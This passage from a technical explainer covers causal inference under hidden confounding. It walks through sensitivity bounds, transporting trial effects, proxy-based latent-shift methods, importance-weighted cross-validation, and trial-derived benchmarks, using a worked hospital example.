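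De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative. Its observational data suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while a trial suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to how long women had already been taking hormones. The table compares the lower bound with a critical value, the smallest Λ at which the observational data can no longer be used to tell whether the therapy helps or harms.

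| Outcome | Women included | Lower bound | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.224 | 1.164 |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.009 | 1.017 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.207 | 1.172 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.052 | 1.017 |

The lower bound is below the critical value only for heart disease among women with no previous use, so the method accepts that analysis and flags the other three. A test for any confounding would flag all four. But the accepted analysis has a lower bound only 0.008 below the critical value, which is an estimate.

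### What the trial must share with deployment

A trial can have the same treatment effect as the deployment population and still give the wrong prediction error. Suppose another hospital runs a trial in which only 20% of patients are severe cases. The recovery rate is 42% with the treatment and 37% without it, so the effect is five percentage points, as at the first hospital. But the crude rule's error is 42% in the trial and 30% at the first hospital. To transfer an effect, researchers need the average effect to be the same in both populations among people with the same recorded variables, but to transfer a prediction error, they need the distribution of outcomes under treatment to be the same among those people.

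The treatment and the outcome must also be the same in deployment as in the trial. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that routine care may deliver a different version of the treatment, and that one person's outcome may depend on how many others receive it. The trial must also include every kind of person found in deployment, unless researchers are willing to extrapolate.

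#### Bounds when outcomes differ

Asiaee and colleagues let the distribution of outcomes differ between trial and target, but for people with the same treatment and recorded variables, no outcome may be more than R times as likely in one population as in the other. They write this limit as Λ, but it is unrelated to the odds of treatment. In the worst case, the highest outcomes are R times as likely and the lowest ones 1/R times as likely, or the reverse.

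Suppose a trial finds recovery rates of 30% with the treatment and 25% without it. If R = 1.5, the recovery rate under treatment in the target population is between 20% and 45%, and the crude rule's error is in the same range. The conclusion that the treatment helps is much less secure, because the range of possible effects includes zero once R reaches 1.10.

This approach needs only the recorded variables of the target population, not its treatments or outcomes, so confounding in the target's records does not matter. In simulations with 500 trial participants, an ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true effect about 70% of the time. With R = 2, the bounds always contained it but were about three and a half times as wide.

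The theoretical bounds are the narrowest that R allows, but the algorithm for computing them can give wider ones because it sorts all outcomes in a treatment arm together and ignores how they depend on the recorded variables. If the trial in the example recorded severity and had equal numbers of severe and mild cases, the theory would give a maximum recovery rate of 41%, while the algorithm would give 45%.

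#### Drift and hidden confounding together

*Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (Mao, Cui and Yang, 2026) also uses the treatments and outcomes in the target population, although a hidden confounder may distort them. Posterior drift means that people with the same recorded variables have different average outcomes in the two populations. In the basic version, the effect in the target population is the trial's effect plus a linear function of the recorded variables. The method picks the linear function that minimises the worst-case squared error over the propensities that Λ allows.

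The method guarantees that this worst-case error will be close to the lowest possible. Mao and colleagues note that the estimated drift need not approach the true drift, and in the hospital example it can be far off. Suppose the hospital runs the trial on its own patients, so the true drift is zero, and fits a constant drift. The estimated effect is then −13.5 × (1 + Λ) points, which is −27 when Λ is 1 and an impossible −135 when Λ is 9. This happens because the constant absorbs the trial's result and the worst-case weights do not have to average 1. In practice, Mao and colleagues penalise large drifts, which keeps the estimate closer to the trial's.

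The method was applied to HIV treatment data from 367 women in the ACTG 175 trial and 429 in an observational cohort. The table shows the estimated effect of newer regimens on CD4 count (cells per cubic millimetre), a measure of immune health.

| Model | No drift | Λ = 1 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 | Λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38 | 30 | 15 | −1 | −31 |
| Random forest | 36 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 15 |

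Mao and colleagues describe the lower estimates as more cautious, and regard the negative ones as too conservative because earlier clinical evidence favours the newer regimens. But the standard deviations range from 15 to 27, so many of the differences could be noise. The direction of change also may not reflect caution. With a constant drift and no penalty, estimates for an outcome like CD4 count generally fall as Λ rises if more than half of the cohort received the treatment, and rise if fewer than half did.

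### Stand-ins for the confounder

A proxy is a recorded variable that the hidden confounder influences. Suppose the hospital's records omit severity but include a blood test that is positive for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, regardless of treatment or recovery.

The hospital should not simply use the test in place of severity. Among treated patients, the recovery rate is 11% for those with a positive test and 22% for the rest. Half of all patients test positive, so weighting by the test gives an error of 17% for the crude rule, still far below 30%.

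If the hospital knows how accurate the test is, it can calculate the error correctly. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 740 tested positive, which implies that 900 were severe cases. Of the 140 who recovered, 82 tested positive, which implies that 90 were severe. The recovery rates are therefore 10% for severe and 50% for mild patients, and half of all patients are severe, so the error is 30%. The result is sensitive to the assumed accuracy, and if the hospital believed that the test was positive for 85% of severe cases and 15% of mild ones, it would calculate an error of 22%.

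#### Records from several hospitals

The hospital doesn't need to know the test's accuracy if it has records from a second hospital with a different mix of treated patients. Suppose 60% of the treated patients there are severe cases. Then 56% of them test positive and 26% recover, compared with 74% and 14% at the first hospital. Both rates depend linearly on the share of severe cases, so a plot of recovery rate against positive-test rate is a straight line through the two hospitals' figures. In deployment, 50% of patients test positive, which corresponds to a recovery rate of 30% on that line.

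Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use kernel methods to extend this idea to more complex data, without estimating the hidden confounder itself. In their experiments, this worked better than methods that do estimate it. The underlying tool is a bridge function h(x, w) of the inputs and the proxy, which satisfies

E[Y | x, population] = E[ h(x, W) | x, population ]

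In the example, h is −3.3% for a positive test and 63.3% for a negative one. These values average 14%, 26% and 30% in the three populations, although they are not themselves recovery rates.

The hospitals must differ enough to determine the line. With 1,000 treated patients at each, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points, but this would rise to about 14 if 85% of the second hospital's treated patients were severe.

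#### Conditions for identification

For a proxy to identify the deployment prediction, the following conditions generally have to hold:

- Only the distribution of the hidden confounder changes between training and deployment, which researchers call latent shift.
- Every value of the confounder that occurs in deployment also occurs in training.
- Among people with the same value of the confounder, the proxy is unrelated to the other variables.
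- The proxy responds differently to different values of the confounder. This is called a rank condition for categories and completeness for continuous variables.
- Something else separates the confounder from the proxy's errors, such as known accuracy, a second kind of variable or data from several populations.

The hospital's new policy is a latent shift if the hospital trains only on treated patients, because severe cases make up 90% of that group in the records and 50% in deployment. Across all patients there is no such shift, because the policy changes who receives treatment, not how common severe cases are. If doctors also considered other recorded variables, such as age, when deciding whom to treat, the distribution of age among treated severe patients would change too, and the first condition would fail.

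*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that cannot distinguish some values of the confounder. Its method groups those values into classes and requires training populations that mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. It also assumes that the classes capture the differences that matter for the outcome, which may not hold. Suppose a test is equally likely to be positive for moderate and severe patients, who recover at rates of 30% and 10%. If the class containing both groups is half moderate in training and entirely moderate in deployment, its recovery rate rises from 20% to 30%, but the test results do not change.

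#### Results of latent-shift methods

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, need only one training population, but it must include a concept variable as well as a proxy. Within each hidden subgroup, the inputs may affect the outcome only through the concept, as when a doctor's summary captures everything in the raw records that matters for a diagnosis. The method first recovers the subgroups' distributions and then reweights them. With u for the subgroup,

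P_deploy(Y | x) ∝ Σ P(Y | x, u) × P(u | x) × P_deploy(u) / P(u)

Unlabelled inputs from deployment are enough to estimate the last ratio. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say the assumptions usually can't be tested because nobody observes the subgroups.

In one simulation, a subgroup's share rose from 10% in the training data to 90% in the new population, and a noisy proxy stood in for the subgroup. An ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.69. A neural-network version of the correction reached 0.81, compared with 0.92 when the subgroups were known. Weighting for covariate shift gave 0.33, worse than guessing. A second version of the correction, based more directly on the identification proof, did worse than the ordinary model when the proxy was this noisy.

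*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* replaces the concept variable with an assumption called weak overlap, and needs either a proxy or several training populations. Weak overlap means that, for each value of the confounder, some inputs give that value a probability of at least η, where η is above one half. The error in the estimated probabilities of the confounder is then at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1). Ignoring the constant, this is 0.01 for η = 0.99, 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 2 for η = 0.6, which is too large to be useful. If the hospital's only input were ambulance arrival, weak overlap would fail among treated patients, because most of them are severe cases whether or not they arrived by ambulance.

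The method trains a network to predict the proxy through a small set of hidden categories, then trains a separate predictor for each category. In deployment, it estimates how common each category has become and reweights the predictors accordingly, without needing the proxy.

On synthetic data with a proxy, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 52% for the best alternative. The table shows its accuracy on US census data after a large shift in the confounder.

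| Task | Hidden confounder | Ordinary training | Best alternative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moving house | State | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

The gains on employment and moving house are within the variation between runs. The gains on commuting, which were the largest, and on health insurance both came with a synthetic proxy, so those tests don't show how well a naturally recorded proxy would work. The comparison with the method of Tsai and colleagues is also uneven, because that method needs both a proxy and several populations, and it received random noise in place of whichever was missing.

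### Choosing between the options

| Option | Data needed | Main untestable assumption | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of deployment patients | Outcomes under treatment | Later patients resemble the sample | Unbiased error with a confidence interval |
| Corrected records | Records and a trial | The correction keeps its form outside the trial | Consistent estimates of the effect |
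| Test of Λ | Records and a trial | Similar people have the same average effect in both | Lower bound on confounding |
| Outcome-shift bounds | A trial and the target's recorded variables | The chosen R is large enough | Range for the average effect |
| Drift with hidden confounding | A trial and the target's records | The form of the drift and the chosen Λ | Near-lowest worst-case loss, not accuracy |
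| Proxy and several populations | A proxy in every population | Only the confounder's distribution changes | Correct predictions in large samples |
| Proxy and one population | A proxy, plus a concept or informative inputs | The proxy and the concept or inputs meet their conditions | Exact or approximate predictions in large samples |

If the hospital can randomise even 50 patients, it should do that first, because the result does not depend on knowing what influenced its doctors' treatment decisions. If it cannot, records from other hospitals with very different treatment policies are the most useful addition to a proxy for the confounder.

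## Testing a corrected model before deployment

After correcting a model for confounding, a developer still has to check that the correction helped. Ordinary held-out records are unsuitable for this because they come from the training population, where models that fit the confounding score better.

Suppose the hospital fits a single recovery rate to its treated patients. The estimate is 14% without importance weights and 30% with them. The table shows each model's mean squared error on held-out treated patients and in deployment, where everyone receives the treatment.

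| Model | Held-out records | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted without weights (14%) | 0.120 | 0.236 |
| Fitted with weights (30%) | 0.146 | 0.210 |

The unweighted model looks better on the held-out records but is worse in deployment.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, add importance weights to the usual procedure:

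1. Divide the records at random into, say, ten parts.
2. Train a candidate model on nine of them.
3. Calculate its loss on each record in the tenth part, multiply each loss by the record's importance weight, and average the results.
4. Repeat until each part has been the held-out part once, then average the ten figures.
5. Do the same for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest figure.

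At the hospital, the weights change the two held-out errors to 0.236 and 0.210, which are the deployment errors.

The procedure is almost unbiased because a held-out record is not used to train the model that predicts it. With that model fixed, the weight cancels the record's probability in the training population, as it does for the weighted error of a single model. If each part contains one record, the expected result is exactly the deployment risk of a model trained on n − 1 records. This holds for any loss and any training method, as long as the weights are finite and known and the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both populations. Without the severity column, the procedure reduces to ordinary cross-validation.

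In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve using 150 noisy points, with deployment inputs near the edge of the training range. They used cross-validation to choose how much to soften the training weights. Weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice. The gains were smaller on 14 sets of brain signals, where weighted cross-validation did better on three, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and tied on the other 11.

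Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score can still rank the wrong model first if it varies too much between samples. With 1,000 held-out treated patients, the hospital would choose the worse of its two models less than 1% of the time. If the doctors had treated 99% of severe patients and 1% of mild ones, the hospital would choose the worse model almost 20% of the time, because the choice would depend mainly on how many of the about ten mild patients in the sample recovered.

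The developer also has to choose the weights before comparing models. Scores computed with different weights measure performance in different target populations, so the lowest score does not identify the best weights.

### Building a test from a randomised trial

A randomised trial gives developers a way to test a correction method against a known answer. They create confounding by selecting participants, apply the method to the selected records, and compare the result with the full trial. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, describe the following sampling rule:

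1. Choose a recorded variable that is related to the outcome, and set a probability of treatment for each of its values.
2. For each participant, draw a treatment at random with that probability.
3. Keep the participant if the drawn treatment matches the one they received in the trial. Otherwise, set the participant aside.

Suppose a trial assigned treatment by coin toss to 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and the developer sets the probabilities at 90% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones. On average, the rule divides the participants as follows:

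| Patients | Kept | Set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 450 | 50 |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 450 |
| Mild, treated | 50 | 450 |
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 50 |

The records kept from the trial have the same confounding as the hospital's records. When the trial's two arms are the same size, the rule keeps half the participants on average, however strong the confounding. Deleting the severity column would make this a test with a hidden confounder.

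The patients set aside are confounded in the opposite direction, so they are not a randomised sample. The crude rule that no treated patient will recover has an error of 14% among the kept patients and 46% among those set aside. Gentzel and colleagues suggest weighting the second group by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of drawing the treatment the patient received. This makes the group resemble the kept patients, so the error returns to 14%. Weighting by 1/(1 − p) instead estimates the error if everyone received treatment, which gives 30%. A simpler option is to reserve part of the trial before sampling.

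Gentzel and colleagues used 37 datasets to compare seven methods for estimating average effects. Fifteen datasets came from trials, on subjects ranging from voter turnout to smoking. Three came from computer systems that researchers can run both with and without a treatment, nine came from simulators, and ten combined real variables with invented outcomes. The methods performed about equally well on most of the trial data, and results were similar for the computer systems and simulators. Performance differed much more between methods on the datasets with invented outcomes. However, the study used default settings and created confounding with only one or two variables. If those variables are weakly related to the outcome, there is little bias for any method to remove.

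#### When the trial's arms differ in size

The sampling rule can also change the mix of patients. Suppose the trial had treated only 30% of participants. The sampling rule would then keep about 340 severe and 660 mild patients, so severe cases would fall from 50% to 34% of the sample. Even with a perfect correction for confounding, the crude rule would have an error of 36% in that population, compared with 30% in the full trial.

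Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, fix this by keeping each participant with probability

P*(T | C) / (M × P(T))

P*(T | C) is the probability the developer chose for the treatment the participant received, given the selecting variable C. P(T) is the probability of that treatment in the trial, and M is the largest value of P*(T | C)/P(T). In the example, this keeps 333 severe and 333 mild patients, treated at the intended rates of 90% and 10% respectively.

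In a simulation with 30% of participants treated, the average error in the estimated effect was 0.222 with the earlier rule and 0.009 with the new one. With 50% treated, both errors were below 0.01.

Keith and colleagues also used a trial with 69,675 records from an academic search engine, which had randomised the order of two buttons. They sampled the records so that a paper's field of study, physics or medicine, became a confounder, but gave the methods only the paper's text. Without any correction, the estimated effect was off by 21% of its true size on average. Double machine learning, which first predicts treatment and outcome and then compares what is left over, had an average error of 13% with decision trees but 191% with linear models, so a badly chosen correction was much worse than none. Keith and colleagues recommend checking the sampling by adjusting for the true confounder. If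 that leaves a larger error than the confounding caused, the sample is not useful for comparing methods.

#### Scoring predicted effects on randomised records

A trial can score a model's predicted treatment effects even though nobody's individual effect is observable. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, start from the squared error of a predicted effect τ̂:

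(τ − τ̂)² = τ² + τ̂² − 2ττ̂

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so they drop it. In the last term they replace the unknown τ with the same participant scores that Kallus and colleagues use, Y/e or −Y/(1 − e), whose average among similar people is τ. A prediction of zero effect scores 0, so a model with a positive score is worse than predicting no effect. In a large trial at the hospital, the confounded estimate of −27 points would score about 0.10 and the correct estimate of +5 points would score −0.0025.

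Yu and Sun trained 16 models on 43,200 confounded samples from 12 trials and scored them on separate randomised records. In 62% of cases, the model was worse than predicting zero effect. Zero is hard to beat when true effects are small, but the result still shows that developers should include it among the candidates. A single average effect is another useful baseline, and where it was better than zero, only 20% of the estimates beat it.

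### Simulated benchmarks and choosing among effect models

Researchers often test models on simulated outcomes because they can then calculate each person's true treatment effect. The most common benchmark is based on IHDP, a trial of support for infants. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) explains how it works. The benchmark's designer created imbalance by removing treated children with non-white mothers, which left some untreated children without comparable treated ones. The average simulated outcome is an exponential function of the variables without treatment and a linear function with treatment. The designer did not intend these formulas to imitate a particular real response, so a method can do well because its assumptions happen to suit them.

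Researchers still use the benchmark. *B-SLIM* (2026) tests a new method on 100 versions of it. These versions have the same children and treatments and differ only in their simulated outcomes, so they are far from being 100 independent tests. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses a version that leaves out the mother's marital status to create hidden confounding. But marital status can also change the size of the treatment effect, so the increase in error comes from both confounding and the loss of a useful predictor.

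*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared rankings of effect models on 112 simulated datasets and five real ones. None of the three best models by true error on the simulated data was among the three best by observable measures on the real data. Simple methods built on XGBoost did well overall, while specialised neural networks such as TARNet and CFR generally did worse.

This does not mean the simulated rankings were wrong. Panagopoulos notes that real data cannot show which model estimates individual effects correctly. Several of the observable measures also compare the raw outcomes of treated and untreated people among those a model ranks highest. That comparison is fair in a randomised dataset but confounded in others, including IHDP, which supplied 100 of the 112 simulated datasets.

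Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, provide a stronger test using data from a real product release. Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random group of users, while others chose to adopt it. For a general measure of computer performance, five correction methods all gave 95% intervals that contained the experimental result. Achieving this required dropping computers with extreme propensity scores, tuning the models and averaging over repeated fits. With the worst-fitting models, even a doubly robust estimate was no better than the raw difference.

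None of the methods worked for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. The best estimate was a fall of 54%, but the experiment showed a fall of 43%. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. The recorded variables barely predicted this outcome among users with the feature (AUC 0.54), a warning sign that was available without the experiment.

When the data do not show clearly which candidate is best, a developer can report several. *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo and Gao, 2025) gives a method that compares the candidates' relative errors and returns a set that, in large samples, contains the best one with a chosen probability. A large set indicates that the evidence does not distinguish between the candidates.

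### Negative controls and falsification tests

A negative control outcome is one that a suspected confounder affects but the treatment cannot. Suppose the blood test that served as a proxy for severity took place before treatment, and was positive for 74% of patients who later received the treatment and 26% of the others. The treatment cannot have caused this gap, so the groups must already have differed. If the records include severity, the gap disappears when the hospital compares patients with the same severity. Conversely, a negative control exposure is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome.

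A gap that remains after adjustment is evidence of a problem, but it does not measure the error in the model's predictions. The gap in blood tests is 48 points, while the crude rule's predictions are off by 16. The cause of a gap might also have no effect on recovery. Finding no gap is only weak evidence against confounding. If the hospital had used wrist fractures as its control, and these were equally common among severe and mild patients, it would have found no gap despite the confounding.

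De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the records with a trial to find a lower bound on confounding. The same comparison can also serve as a falsification test. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) extends such tests to studies that lose track of some participants before the outcome occurs.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, describe a test for hidden confounding that needs records from several places but no trial. They assume that how doctors choose treatments varies independently of how patients respond. A hidden confounder can make the two appear related. For example, suppose several hospitals treat 90% of severe and 10% of mild patients, but none records severity. Hospitals with a larger share of severe cases will treat more patients and will also tend to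 see worse outcomes among both treated and untreated patients.

| Severe cases | Patients treated | Recovered, of the treated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 74% | 11% |

Hospitals that treat more patients have lower recovery rates among the treated, and the test could detect this pattern with enough hospitals. But Karlsson and Krijthe point out that a rejection does not show which assumption failed. For instance, doctors might treat more patients where the treatment works better, which would violate the independence assumption even without a hidden confounder.

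The test can also miss confounding. Suppose instead that half of the patients at every hospital are severe cases, and the hospitals treat 90%, 80% and 70% of severe patients and 10%, 20% and 30% of mild ones. The recovery rates among the treated are 14%, 18% and 22%, all well below the 30% expected if everyone received treatment. But each hospital treats half of its patients, so there is no variation in treatment rates to compare with recovery.

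Sensitivity analysis can mislead in a similar way. In the Windows study, a hidden confounder would need to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in treatment and outcome to reduce the biased estimate to zero. For the correct estimate, 1.3% would be enough. The biased estimate looked safer because it was so large, and the usual check only tests whether the effect could be zero. Young and Dillon recommend also checking against other values that matter for the decision, such as the cost of treatment.

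No test based only on the records can establish ignorability. Without the severity column, the original hospital's records are identical to the coin-toss hospital's, so any such test would give the same result at both, even though ignorability holds only at the coin-toss hospital.

### What to report

A developer can report the evidence in the following order. The figures are for the crude rule at the original hospital, with severity recorded.

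1. **Target.** State who will receive the treatment and what mix of patients to expect. Here everyone will, and half are severe cases.
2. **Overlap.** Give the range of propensities, the number of treated patients in the rarest group and the share of records dropped. The hospital has propensities of 10% and 90%, 100 treated mild patients and no dropped records. In the Windows study, trimming removed 32% of the non-randomised records, so the estimates apply only to the kinds of computers that remained.
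3. **Effective sample size.** Give it with the largest weight. The usual formula makes the hospital's 1,000 treated patients worth 360, with a largest weight of 5.
4. **Weighted error.** Give it beside the unweighted error, with a confidence interval, and say how the weights and the model were chosen. The hospital's figures are 30% weighted, with an interval of about 23% to 37%, and 14% unweighted.
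5. **Sensitivity range.** Show how the error could change if a confounder is missing, and explain the choice of Λ. With Λ = 2, the hospital's range is 18.5% to 42% before sampling error. Report a range for each candidate model, because the ranking can change, as it did in the Parkinson's study by Csillag and colleagues.
6. **Falsification tests.** List every test, including those that found nothing, and say which kinds of confounding each could have detected.
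7. **Randomised check.** Give the number of randomised patients and the error among them, or say that there was no such check. The hospital's interval of about 17% to 43% from 45 randomly chosen patients is wider than the interval for the weighted error, but it remains valid if the records have missed a confounder.
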